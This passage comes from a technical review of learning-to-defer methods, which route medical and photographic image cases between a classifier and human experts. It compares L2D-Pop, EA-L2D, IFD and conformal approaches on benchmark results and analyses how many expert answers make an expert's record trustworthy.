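When the experts had distinct specialties ($p=0.1$), L2D-Pop deferred cases that the experts were more likely to get right, and the system was more accurate than the average-expert baseline. The encoder gained more than fine-tuning did. As expected, the advantage shrank as $p$ rose towards 0.95 and the experts became alike. However, five of the ten test experts had also been in the training data, so the results mix familiar and unseen experts. With a cap on the share of deferred cases, the encoder matched the baseline on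 traffic signs and skin lesions only for the most specialised experts.

In these experiments, an expert's skill depended only on the class, so a class profile could have described it completely. Another experiment, more relevant to T and U, grouped the 100 classes of a different photograph collection into 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. The model and the context sets used only the broad classes. Each expert knew something about four broad classes and was always right on three of the five subclasses in each. On the other two, it was right with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed.

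With $p=0.1$, a class profile for one of these four broad classes would settle at about 0.66, although the expert is right with probability 1.00 on the three familiar subclasses and about 0.15 on the other two. The encoder with cross-attention produced a more accurate system than the plain encoder did, and it beat fine-tuning by a wider margin. A context set of 100 photographs contains only about one photograph per subclass, so the network was getting useful information from very few similar cases.

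This is the best evidence in the paper for a record that depends on the case. But the differences within a class were very large, and the training experts had the same kind of differences. The experiment also didn't include a class profile for comparison.

### Filling in the missing training answers

L2D-Pop is expensive to train because it needs expert answers on training images. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) generates most of these answers instead of collecting them. Its network uses attention over an expert's context set to predict whether that expert will be right on an image. Training can start from two expert answers per class, which is 20 in total on CIFAR-10. For images without an expert answer, the network trains on its own predictions when their confidence is at least 95 percent.

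The network then fills in an answer for every expert on every training image. If it predicts the expert is right, it copies the true class. Otherwise, it picks a wrong class at random. L2D-Pop trains on the completed data. In tests on three image datasets, its accuracy quickly approached that of a version trained on all the real answers.

The simulated experts made this task easy. On CIFAR-10, each was always right in eight classes and always wrong in the other two, so one answer per class would have been enough to determine the whole profile. The procedure would misrepresent T. Even if the network correctly estimated T's chance of being right on every pneumonia image at 0.75, the procedure would pick "right" each time as the more likely outcome, and the generated T would never miss a case of pneumonia. Drawing the answers at random with the predicted probability would fix this. The procedure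 works better for U, whose success is completely predictable, provided that the network has learned to distinguish the scanners.

### Choosing the expert who can separate the remaining classes

The training-free method of Bary and colleagues uses a different part of the confusion matrix for each case. It selects that part with conformal prediction, which needs a set of *calibration* images with known classes.

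Suppose the hospital wants lists of diagnoses that include the true one 90 percent of the time. It runs the model on 1,000 calibration images and records the probability the model gave each image's true diagnosis. If about 90 percent of these probabilities are at least 0.25, the cutoff is 0.25, and the list for a new image contains every diagnosis with at least that probability. The 90 percent guarantee holds on average over all images if new images resemble the calibration images, but the rate can be lower for a particular kind of image.

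The example image has probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, so its list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If a list has only one class, the system gives that class as its answer. Otherwise, it defers to the expert with the highest *segregativity*, which is the expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true class and the expert's answer are on the list:

$$\varsigma_E(\Gamma)=\frac{\#\{b: m_b=y_b,\;y_b\in\Gamma\}}{\#\{b: m_b\in\Gamma,\;y_b\in\Gamma\}}.$$

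The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for the list and $\#$ for the number of past cases. The confusion matrices above give these scores:

| Classes on the list | T | U | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, heart failure | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/60 = 1.00 | U |
| Pneumonia, healthy | 70/70 = 1.00 | 70/80 = 0.88 | T |

The system can break ties at random or choose the cheapest expert. If no class reaches the cutoff, it defers to the expert with the highest overall accuracy.

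For the example image, the system asks U, who never confuses the two diseases. But the score leaves out the 20 sick patients whom U called healthy, just as it left out expert Q's mistakes in the earlier example. T and U each have a 0.78 chance of being right over both scanners, and on an old-scanner image U's chance is 0.12. Leaving out those answers would make sense if radiologists had to choose from the list, as some other conformal systems require, and if U could then tell the two diseases apart on the old scanner too. Leaving them out is harder to justify when the expert can give any answer.

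The decision to defer also doesn't depend on the experts' skill. A list of two diagnoses leads to deferral even if everyone on duty is less accurate than the model. The hospital can adjust for skill only by changing the 90 percent target for all images. If its experts are weak, it can lower the target, which shortens the lists and reduces deferral.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on answers from real people. In CIFAR10-H, 2,571 people each labelled 200 of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. With one standard image classifier, the system reached 99.57 percent accuracy, compared with 92.39 percent for the classifier alone and 98.95 percent for the best available annotator on each photograph. It deferred about 5,600 of 9,000 photographs to people. On ImageNet16-H, where people saw distorted photographs and the models received clean ones, the largest gain in accuracy was from 97.51 to 98.56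 percent, with about 11 of 200 photographs deferred.

A more detailed record improved results in a comparison that used the same classifier, the same lists and about 6,000 deferred photographs. Choosing annotators by overall accuracy gave 99.03 percent, and choosing them by segregativity gave 99.38 percent, or about 56 mistakes in 9,000 photographs instead of 87. Choosing by segregativity also spread the work more widely, so that each person asked had up to 11 times fewer questions to answer. The experimenters chose the coverage target that gave the highest accuracy, so a hospital that had to choose it in advance might do slightly worse.

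The revised version of the paper adds the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000 and compares how many expert labels the methods need. It reports that the conformal method needs up to 91.3 percent fewer, based on 1,500 expert-labelled cases against 17,196 for a trained method without pretraining. Of the 1,500, 800 are used to assess an expert and 700 to choose the coverage target and scoring formula. For skin lesions, assessing an expert takes only 140 answers, so most of the labels are used to choose the settings.

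### When more detail is worth its cost

Suppose an expert's accuracy on one scanner differs from the class average $a$ by $\delta$. The hospital can estimate it from all $n$ answers in the class, which introduces an error of $\delta$, or from only the $n_s$ answers on that scanner, which is noisier. The scanner-specific estimate has the smaller average squared error when, roughly,

$$\delta^2>a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n_s}-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

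With 40 pneumonia answers, 10 of them from the old scanner, and a class accuracy of 0.75, the two estimates are equally accurate when the difference is 12 percentage points. U's difference is 75 points, so the finer record is clearly better. T's is zero, so the finer record only doubles the standard error, from 0.07 to 0.14. A better estimate is useful only if it can change a decision. If the model were right on 99 percent of old-scanner images, those images should stay with the model whichever radiologist was on duty.

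If the hospital already suspects that the scanner affects accuracy, it can keep a Beta estimate for each class and scanner instead of learning a measure of similarity. Each estimate starts near the class average. For pneumonia, a prior of $\mathrm{Beta}(3,1)$ has a mean of 0.75 and carries as much weight as four answers. After U gets none of 10 old-scanner images right, the estimate falls to 3/14, or 0.21. An expert who has seen no old-scanner images stays at 0.75. This record doesn't use the names of the diagnoses, and it is still easy to interpret.

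A hospital can also directly record the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. A single accuracy figure for each class would average over this decline.

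Mou and colleagues' system combines the new image with whether the expert was right the last time, and a recurrent network carries a summary forward from case to case. At run time, the system can learn whether the expert was right only on cases it deferred, so between deferrals it reuses the last outcome it observed. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time, it outperformed standard deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. But they designed it to track a known expert whose performance changes, and a new expert has no recent outcomes for it to use.

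Learned records are most useful when nobody knows in advance which details matter. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats an expert as equally reliable on every case of a class, whereas some trained systems can adapt to details such as dialect in hate speech detection. They argue that their good results suggest this limitation is often not serious. Their experts were real people, but sorting photographs of everyday objects may involve fewer hidden differences of this kind than reading X-rays from several machines.

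Strong and colleagues argue that L2D-Pop's learned descriptions fit the training experts too closely. When they plotted these descriptions for retinal scans with four classes, new specialists appeared among the training specialists instead of forming their own groups. The plot is weak evidence, because the software positions each new point by its similarity to points already on the map, which makes a separate group unlikely. In one case, the model's top class was the specialty of a training expert but not of the new one. L2D-Pop gave deferral a score of 0.42, while EA-L2D gave it −0.95. L2D-Pop's score shows an actual error, but only for that case.

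It is also unclear whether the fine detail caused the error. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes the error to encoders that process classes in fixed positions, a flaw that a coarse record can share. A fine record can avoid it because the weighted accuracy $\hat a(x,E)$ depends on which images are similar and whether the expert was right, but not on what any class is called. Its similarity measure could still fit the training experts too closely. If those experts differed in which scanners' images they read well, and a new radiologist struggles with images of children, the system may compare images by scanner rather than by the patient's age, however many answers the radiologist gives.

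A learned record is therefore most promising for a hospital network with many training experts whose strengths vary within each class in ways that new experts are likely to share. If there are only a few training experts, or the new experts have a very different background, class accuracies are safer. The hospital can keep separate counts for any scanner or patient group that it already suspects affects experts' accuracy.

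## Experiments with experts not seen in training

The evidence for using class accuracies with unfamiliar experts comes mainly from experiments. Strong and colleagues compared EA-L2D with L2D-Pop and two simpler methods on four collections of medical images: HAM10000, Blood Cells, Retinal OCT (cross-sectional scans of the retina, in four classes) and Liver Tumours (radiological images, in 11 classes). They used real images but simulated the experts, because privacy rules and practical difficulties make it hard to collect answers from many medical experts.

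### How the simulation works

Each simulated expert has one specialty and always recognises it. On a case from any other class, the expert gives the right answer with probability $p$, called the overlap, and otherwise picks a class at random. A random pick is sometimes right, so with $K$ classes the expert's accuracy outside the specialty is

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}.$$

On Blood Cells, which has eight classes, overlaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give expert accuracies of 0.30, 0.56 and 0.83. The choice of expert matters a great deal at an overlap of 0.2, but the experts are nearly interchangeable at 0.8. Every expert answers a context set with an average of 15 cases per class, for a total of 60 cases for the retinal scans and 165 for the liver tumours.

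Strong and colleagues split the classes into two groups to create unfamiliar experts. On Blood Cells, four experts specialise in the first group of classes and four others in the second. In the test with familiar specialties, the system trains with the first four experts and is then tested with them. In the test with new specialties, it trains with the other four and is then tested with the first four. The system is tested with the same four experts both times, so a lower score in the second test must come from the training and not from weaker experts. Strong and colleagues repeated each test with ten random draws of experts.

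A system's accuracy depends on how many cases it defers. Strong and colleagues therefore rank the cases by their deferral margins, defer the top share $d$, and measure accuracy for every $d$ from 0 to 1. The *system score* is the average accuracy of all final answers over these deferral rates. The *expert score* is the average accuracy of the experts on the cases they receive:

$$\text{system score}=\int_0^1 A_{\text{sys}}(d)\,\mathrm{d}d,\qquad \text{expert score}=\int_0^1 A_{\text{exp}}(d)\,\mathrm{d}d.$$

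In the paper, these are called AURSAC and AURDAC.

### Results with new specialties

The largest difference between the two methods was on Blood Cells with an overlap of 0.2. With new specialties, EA-L2D had a system score of 0.83 and L2D-Pop had 0.65, which matches the paper's reported relative improvement of up to 28 percent. With familiar specialties, both methods scored 0.82.

| Images | Overlap | Familiar: EA-L2D | Familiar: L2D-Pop | New: EA-L2D | New: L2D-Pop |
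|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| HAM10000 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| HAM10000 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Blood Cells | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Blood Cells | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Blood Cells | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
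| Retinal OCT | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Liver Tumours | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Liver Tumours | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Liver Tumours | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With new specialties, EA-L2D's lead is between 0.07 and 0.18 at the lowest overlap and between 0.00 and 0.03 at the highest. The lead shrinks as expected, because the choice of expert matters less when every expert is good at everything. With familiar specialties the two methods are mostly close, though EA-L2D clearly leads on Liver Tumours at an overlap of 0.5. Strong and colleagues report that L2D-Pop always did significantly worse with new specialties than with familiar ones, while EA-L2D rarely did.

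The expert scores give a better idea of what went wrong. Suppose a system ignored skill and gave every case to an arbitrary expert. Averaged over randomly drawn specialties, that expert would be right with probability

$$\frac1K+\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\Big(p+\frac{1-p}{K}\Big).$$

The first term covers cases that happen to fall in the expert's specialty, and the second covers all the others. At an overlap of 0.2, this chance level compares with the published expert scores as follows:

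| Images | Chance level | L2D-Pop, familiar | L2D-Pop, new | EA-L2D, new | Fixed pool, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Blood Cells | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Liver Tumours | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

With new specialties, L2D-Pop matched cases to experts about as well as a system that had no information about the experts. The same was true at the higher overlaps. On Blood Cells, for example, its expert scores were 0.60 and 0.84, compared with chance levels of 0.62 and 0.85. L2D-Pop had 120 answers from each new expert, but these answers had no visible benefit.

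This failure is to be expected from an encoder with separate weights for each class position. None of the training experts specialised in the classes where the test experts were strong, so the network had no examples from which to learn what strength in those positions meant.

For the retinal scans, L2D-Pop trained on only two experts and deferred to them correctly within their specialties. Strong and colleagues hypothesise that it then misidentified new experts as these two, which would explain why the new experts appeared among them in the plot of its descriptions of experts. The expert scores are stronger evidence of the failure than the plot because they cover every test case, but they don't show its cause.

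The chance-level score in the last column of the table is harder to explain. The fixed-pool method of Verma and colleagues, which has one output per expert, trained on answers from the same experts it later worked with, so it should have learned their specialties. With enough data, minimizing its loss leads to the optimal rule. The score suggests that something went wrong in training, so this comparison is weak evidence against fixed pools in general.

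The remaining baseline trains a single "defer" output on the experts' most common answer to each image and ignores individual experts' records. With new specialties, its system scores were about the same as L2D-Pop's, and on HAM10000 they were slightly higher at overlaps of 0.5 and 0.8 (0.76 and 0.88, compared with 0.75 and 0.86).

### Experts with several strengths

Real specialists often know more than one class well. Strong and colleagues tested the effect of varying the number of classes each expert had mastered, using Blood Cells and Liver Tumours with an overlap of 0.5. They trained on one expert, then tested on that expert and on a new one. EA-L2D continued to outperform L2D-Pop as the number of mastered classes grew, and by a larger margin for the new expert. Some of the differences they mark as significant meet only a 10 percent threshold, looser than the 5 percent they use elsewhere.

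Strong and colleagues attribute the result to EA-L2D's separate statistics for each class. That may be part of the reason, but the loss rewards deferral in only one of an expert's strong classes, and the rejector receives the expert's accuracy in at most two. L2D-Pop was also at a disadvantage because it learns how experts differ by comparing many of them, and here it had only one to learn from. Only one expert was available at a time, so the test measured whether the system could tell when to defer, but not whether it could choose between two experts with several strengths each.

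### What the experiments favour

The simulated experts suit EA-L2D's loss unusually well. The loss rewards deferral only in an expert's best class, and experts with low overlap are of little use in other classes. On Blood Cells, an expert with an overlap of 0.2 is right on 30 percent of cases outside the specialty, so a system loses almost nothing by never deferring those cases. The main comparison includes no generalists like dermatologist J.

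The split between training and test specialties is also extreme. This makes it a clean test of class-blindness, because a method can succeed only by applying what it learned from one specialty to another. But a hospital that trains its system on forty physicians will probably have someone strong in nearly every diagnosis, and a newcomer will usually resemble one of them. L2D-Pop learned from two to six experts in these tests, compared with ten in the main experiments of Tailor and colleagues, and it might do much better with more variety.

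Training with randomly permuted labels, which *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* leaves to future work, might help too. Until someone tries it, we can't tell whether L2D-Pop needs a different architecture or only different training.

A comparison with the full-profile rule, which needs no trained rejector, would also be useful. The simulated experts satisfy the class-level assumption exactly, so the rule should do very well on them. None of the three baselines uses this rule. The experiments therefore support using class accuracies, but they don't show that EA-L2D's small network uses them well.

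### Averaging over every deferral rate

The system score gives a lot of weight to high deferral rates, which few clinics would choose. Suppose two methods keep equally easy cases but send the others to experts of different accuracy. At deferral rate $d$, the difference in system accuracy is $d$ times the difference in expert accuracy. If the difference in expert accuracy were the same at every rate, three quarters of the lead in the system score would come from deferral rates above 50 percent, and only 1 percent from rates below 10 percent.

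For Blood Cells with new specialties, the lead of 0.18 therefore overstates the gain at a normal workload. With expert accuracies of 0.78 and 0.34, a clinic that deferred 10 percent of its cases would get about 4 more correct answers per hundred cases, rather than 18. The true number could be higher if EA-L2D defers its best matches first.

Deferring most cases to these experts would make little sense. If L2D-Pop's experts were right on 34 percent of cases at every deferral rate, they contributed 0.17 to its system score of 0.65. The classifier then contributed the other 0.48, out of a possible 0.50, so it was right on about 96 percent of the cases it kept. The four specialists cover about half the cases, so deferring everything would give an accuracy of only about 65 percent, even if every case in their specialties went to the right person.

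Strong and colleagues have good reason to consider many deferral rates, since clinics differ in how much expert time they have. They also define versions of both scores that stop at a deferral rate of 10 or 50 percent, which would be closer to what most clinics need. But the main comparison uses the full range, so it doesn't show what happens at the default threshold of zero. At that threshold, a network that learned EA-L2D's loss exactly would never defer. Its full-range score could still be high, because that score depends on the order of the margins and not on whether they are above zero.

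One finding suggests that trained networks depart from that limit. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that the system defers too often when the loss uses the expert's estimated accuracy without the cautious lower bound. In theory, a network trained on that version wouldn't defer at the default threshold either. So either trained networks don't reach the minimum of the loss, or the finding concerns a different threshold. In EA-L2D's own version of this test, the lower bound made the system more robust to weak experts with uncertain records without reducing its overall performance.

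### Less regular experts and human annotators

The IFD experiments address some of these problems. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* uses two kinds of simulated expert for HAM10000, Blood Cells and Liver Tumours. The accuracy of "variable" specialists differs greatly between classes, while that of "stable" specialists is more even. An expert's chance of being right can also differ between two cases of the same class, so the class-level assumption no longer holds by construction.

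IFD and L2D-Pop performed similarly with stable specialists. IFD did better with variable specialists, especially when the pattern of strengths was new. IFD's lead over L2D-Pop with new variable specialists was less than half of EA-L2D's lead at an overlap of 0.2, if the scores in Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on HAM10000 OOD*, part of an online compilation of benchmark results, are right. In that case, the advantage shrank as the experts became more realistic. The comparison is rough because the two simulations differ in several ways and because any method for choosing experts gains less when the experts are more alike.

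The paper argues that the new simulation favours L2D-Pop, because its cross-attention version can in principle learn which cases within a class an expert gets wrong, and IFD cannot. On this view, IFD's lead is a conservative estimate.

The argument is fair, but L2D-Pop benefits only if it can learn those simulated differences from a small context set. On the medical images, the version that compares cases did about as well as the plain encoder, so it apparently gained little from the extra detail.

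IFD also stayed ahead of L2D-Pop when the researchers corrupted the input images, probably because IFD's profile of an expert records only whether each past answer was right. L2D-Pop also processes the past images, so corruption can change its description of the expert even when the answers are the same.

ImageNet-16H is a more realistic test because the answers come from people, who labelled photographs at several levels of distortion. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that IFD generalises better to unseen experts here too. In the scores compiled in Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* and *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*, L2D-Pop did about as well with new patterns of strength as with familiar ones. IFD's lead was small in both cases and only slightly larger with the new patterns, so it is unclear whether better generalisation explains it.

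If those scores are right, class-blindness explains little of IFD's lead on human answers. A class-blind rule should help most when experts' strengths appear in new classes, where L2D-Pop should lose accuracy, as it did with the perfect specialists. Perhaps the two groups of annotators were too similar to reveal the problem, since people who label everyday objects probably don't have specialties as distinct as those of a melanoma expert and a mole expert. IFD may simply have had a less noisy estimate of how good each person was. That would still be a useful advantage, but it would be stronger evidence for using simple performance statistics than for removing the class names.

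### An outside comparison

The only published comparison by another group gave a different ranking. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) used EA-L2D and L2D-Pop as baselines for their method, FALCON. FALCON accounts for how many cases an expert has already handled. Their simulated experts become more accurate at the start of a session of 100 or 200 cases, then less accurate as they tire. At any moment, an expert is equally accurate in every class, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other classes.

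Zhang and colleagues trained EA-L2D and L2D-Pop on 16 newly simulated experts in each pass through the data. In one condition, the experts' accuracy stayed above 80 percent for the whole session, so fatigue mattered little. The photographs came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on Cifar100 Sustained High Performance (test)* lists these scores for experts whose fatigue pattern the methods had not trained on specifically, averaged over all deferral rates:

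| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FALCON | 79.70 |
| Ordinary deferral, classifier and rejector trained together | 77.25 |
| L2D-Pop | 76.38 |
| Ordinary deferral, classifier and rejector trained separately | 75.22 |
| EA-L2D | 72.23 |

EA-L2D came last, about four points behind L2D-Pop. Its score is about what random deferral would achieve. The classifier was right on 65 percent of the photographs, so deferring at random to an expert with at least 80 percent accuracy would give an average of at least 72.5. L2D-Pop also beat EA-L2D by 3.8 points in Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on Cifar100 Normal Fatigue (test)* and by 2.1 in its *Learning to Defer on Cifar100 Rapid Fatigue (test)*.

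Zhang and colleagues blame the class-by-class counting, which they say doesn't scale to many classes and makes the system rely too much on its own classifier. A more specific explanation is that EA-L2D's loss rewards deferral only on the expert's best class. If an expert is equally good in 100 classes, luck in the context set determines which one looks best. The loss then rewards deferral on about one training photograph in a hundred, although the expert could answer at least 80 of them correctly. The full-profile rule would avoid this problem because it counts an expert's accuracy in every class, but it would still need to estimate 100 accuracies from a limited record.

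The number of classes can't be the only factor, since EA-L2D did well with 11 classes of liver tumour. Zhang and colleagues also used three smaller collections. On images of colon tissue (four classes) and mouse bone (three classes), EA-L2D and L2D-Pop were only slightly better than ordinary deferral. On photographs sorted into eight emotions, both outperformed it at medium workloads. With few classes, EA-L2D did not fall behind as it did on CIFAR-100, but knowing an expert's record helped little when the experts had no specialties.

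Strong and colleagues tested experts who were perfect in one class and often weak elsewhere, while Zhang and colleagues tested experts with no specialty, so this is not a replication. EA-L2D's loss is well suited to the first kind of expert but badly suited to the second. Most physicians probably fall somewhere between, with moderate strengths in several diagnoses. The results for IFD's variable specialists are the closest published evidence on such physicians.

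As of early December 2026, no independent group had replicated the EA-L2D or IFD experiments, and no one had studied either method with real experts who join a working system after training. The ImageNet-16H annotators labelled their photographs in advance, so an experiment can look up their answers but can't observe how they would handle cases that a system chose for them. Bary and colleagues also tested their conformal method on human answers recorded in advance, although every annotator was in a sense new because the method has no rejector to train. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows the pool of experts to change, which is closer to a hospital's situation, but its method doesn't learn about experts from a context set.

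## How many answers an expert must give before the record can be trusted

In the medical experiments, each new expert answered about 15 cases per class. Strong and colleagues prove how many answers are enough to identify an expert's best class, and *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* keeps the same bound. In both methods, the rejector's inputs and the training loss depend on this class.

### A bound for finding the best class

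Let $\Delta$ be the expert's *lead*, the difference between their true accuracy in their best class and in their second-best class. Let $\delta$ be the risk of picking the wrong class that the clinic will accept. According to Proposition 1 of EA-L2D, the class with the highest measured accuracy is the true best class with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the expert answers at least

$$n\;\geq\;\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

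cases in each of the $K$ classes.

Another class can appear better than the best class only if at least one measured accuracy is off from its true value by $\Delta/2$ or more. For any one class, the probability of an error that large is at most $2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its true value. The probability that at least one of the $K$ classes has such an error is therefore at most $2Ke^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound.

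If a clinic has seven diagnoses and wants 95 percent confidence, the logarithm is 5.63. An expert with a lead of 0.3 then needs 126 answers per class, or 882 in total. At half a minute per photograph, that is more than seven hours of work. With a lead of 0.1, the bound rises to 1,127 answers per class. The number of classes has less effect on the answers per class. With 100 diagnoses and a lead of 0.3, the bound is 185 per class, though the total is 18,500.

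The most specialized simulated experts on HAM10000 are always right in their specialty and right 31 percent of the time elsewhere. Their lead is about 0.69, for which the bound requires 24 answers per class. The experiment had 15, so it falls short even in its easiest condition.

Fifteen answers per class can still be enough, because meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary. These specialists make no mistakes in their best class, so another class can only tie with it if the expert gets all 15 of that class's cases right. The probability of that is about one in 35 million for each class. Even five answers per class would put the right class alone at the top about 98 percent of the time.

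Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for the noisiest possible expert, someone who is right about half the time. The bound is also loose because the proof requires an accurate estimate for every class, including classes with no chance of coming first. For a less extreme expert, with an accuracy of 0.90 in one class and 0.60 in the other six, the bound requires 126 answers per class. With 25 answers per class, the right class ranks first without a tie 96 percent of the time. With 15, this falls to 85 percent.

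An expert must give many answers when they are only slightly more accurate in their specialty than in other classes, and no number is enough for a generalist, who has no lead in any class. At an overlap of 0.8, the HAM10000 experts are right 83 percent of the time outside their specialty, and the bound requires 384 answers per class. With 15 answers per class, at least one other class ties with the specialty in about 31 percent of context sets.

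Ranking two classes in the wrong order should do little harm when the expert is almost equally good at both. It does none under the full-profile rule, which uses only the expert's chance of being right on the case at hand. Errors in the class estimates also partly cancel out when that rule adds them up. For an expert with 75 percent accuracy in every class and 15 answers in each, the standard error is 0.11 for a single class but 0.07 for the sum on the example photograph (0.48 melanoma, 0.40 mole, 0.12 other). EA-L2D and IFD are more vulnerable to ranking mistakes, because their loss gives one class full reward and the other none even when the two are nearly tied.

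### Unequal numbers of answers

Proposition 1 has a gap that could affect a clinic. Its proof compares raw accuracies, whereas the algorithm ranks classes by the means of their Beta distributions. The two rankings agree when every class has the same number of answers, but can differ otherwise. For example, an expert who is right on 3 of 3 cases of a rare diagnosis and 45 of 50 moles has raw accuracies of 1.00 and 0.90, but Beta means of 0.80 and 0.88. The algorithm therefore ranks moles above the rare diagnosis, the reverse of the ranking used in the proof.

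Under the flat prior, the posterior mean after $n$ answers differs from the raw accuracy by at most $1/(n+2)$, so the proof still works if it allows for that difference. For seven classes and a lead of 0.3, the minimum then rises from 126 to 139 answers in every class, though some classes may have many more.

Getting enough cases in every class is hard when some diagnoses are rare. A clinic that chose its context cases at random would need about 12,600 photographs to get 126 of a diagnosis that makes up 1 percent of cases, so it should instead choose old cases by their known diagnosis.

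### Letting experts rate themselves

Since long records are expensive, Strong and colleagues allow experts to add their own assessment. The expert states an accuracy $a$ for a class and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 in that claim. The designer sets a strength $s$, which limits how much any claim can count. The claim then enters the Beta prior as imaginary answers. A formula that does this is

$$\alpha=1+c\,(s-2)\,a,\qquad \beta=1+c\,(s-2)\,(1-a).$$

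When the confidence $c$ is 0, this is the flat prior again. With full confidence, the prior peaks at the claimed accuracy, with a total weight of $s$.

Suppose a dermatologist claims, with confidence 0.9, to recognise 95 percent of melanomas but actually recognises only 40 percent. If the strength is 10, the prior is $\mathrm{Beta}(7.84,\,1.36)$, with a mean of 0.85. Proposition 2 concerns how many real answers it takes to correct such a claim.

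The final estimate can be wrong for two reasons: the claim pulls it upwards, and the answers themselves are a random sample. To keep the total error under 0.1, the clinic can allow 0.05 for each. After $n$ answers, the claim shifts the estimate by

$$\frac{\alpha-0.4\,(\alpha+\beta)}{\alpha+\beta+n}=\frac{4.16}{9.2+n},$$

which falls to 0.05 at 74 answers. For the sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality asks for $2\ln(2/0.05)/0.1^2$, or 738 answers, at 95 percent confidence. The guarantee needs both, so it takes 738.

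An expert who claimed nothing would also need 738 answers by this argument, so the false claim doesn't explain the larger number. The argument is again very cautious. By the usual normal approximation, about 125 answers keep the error under 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 90 under the flat prior. The clinic therefore needs about 35 more answers in that class because of the false claim.

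The claim does more damage if the clinic stops early. After 6 right answers out of 15, the flat prior gives an estimate of 0.41 and a cautious weight of 0.30 in the training loss. With the claim, the estimate is 0.57 and the weight is 0.47, which is above the true accuracy. The lower confidence bound fails as a safeguard because the imaginary answers also make the estimate look more certain. Lowering $s$ limits the damage but also reduces what an honest and accurate claim can contribute.

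Strong and colleagues simulated an expert who was right on 95 percent of cases in one class and 40 percent in the others. An accurate claim, used as a prior with a strength of 15, helped about as much as 50 context answers. A benefit of this size is unsurprising given the formula above, because a fully confident claim at that strength counts as 13 extra answers in each class. The simulation does not show how accurate real physicians' claims would be, and the paper acknowledges wrong priors as a limitation.

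Using experts' self-assessments also makes the rule less expert-agnostic. Proposition 3 of EA-L2D assumes that the rejector's only information about an expert comes from the context set. If profiles also reflect self-assessments, two dermatologists with identical answers can have different profiles because one is more self-assured.

### What a hospital or a job title adds

A clinic usually knows something about a new physician before they answer their first case, such as where they trained and how long they have practised. A strictly identity-free rule can't use this information. How much this matters depends on how much such facts reveal about skill and how many of the physician's answers the clinic already has.

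Suppose half of the physicians who might join are senior and half are junior. On melanomas, the seniors' accuracies average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the juniors' average 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The clinic could start each physician's estimate from the flat prior, the average of all physicians, or the average of the physician's own group. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated accuracy for each starting point.

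| Starting estimate | No answers | 15 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| Average of all physicians | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.042 |
| Average of the physician's own group | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.039 |

Much of the improvement over the flat prior doesn't require knowing who the expert is. The average of all physicians is the same starting point for everyone, so a rule that uses it still treats experts with equal records equally. L2D-Pop can learn something like this average from its training experts. Also knowing seniority is worth about 13 answers per class in this example. That is almost a full context set of the size used in the medical experiments, but seniority hardly matters after a hundred answers.

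Starting from a group's average improves the estimates overall, but makes them worse for some physicians. For example, a junior who recognises 85 percent of melanomas might get 13 of the first 15 right. The estimate of the junior's true rate is 0.80 if it starts from the average of all physicians, but 0.70 if it starts from the juniors' average. With the lower estimate, the system may withhold cases that this physician would have diagnosed correctly. A group average can also be wrong for everyone in the group, for instance when a hospital changes how it trains its juniors. The same danger led to identity-free rules.

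A clinic can use seniority to set the prior and still give the rejector only its six numbers. It can keep the prior weak so that real answers soon outweigh it. The system is then no longer identity-free, because two people with the same answers can get different scores, but the difference shrinks as their records grow. I expect this to be the better choice for a clinic that can collect only a handful of answers per class, provided the group averages come from people doing the same work.

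### Records that go out of date

Both propositions assume that the expert's accuracy stays the same while the answers accumulate. If it changes, the oldest answers don't reflect the expert's current accuracy, and a long record can give a worse estimate than a short one.

Suppose an expert's accuracy is now about 75 percent and has been falling steadily by an amount $r$ per case. If the clinic averages only the latest $n$ answers, the average lags behind by about half that window, and its squared error is roughly

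$$\Big(\frac{rn}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{n}.$$

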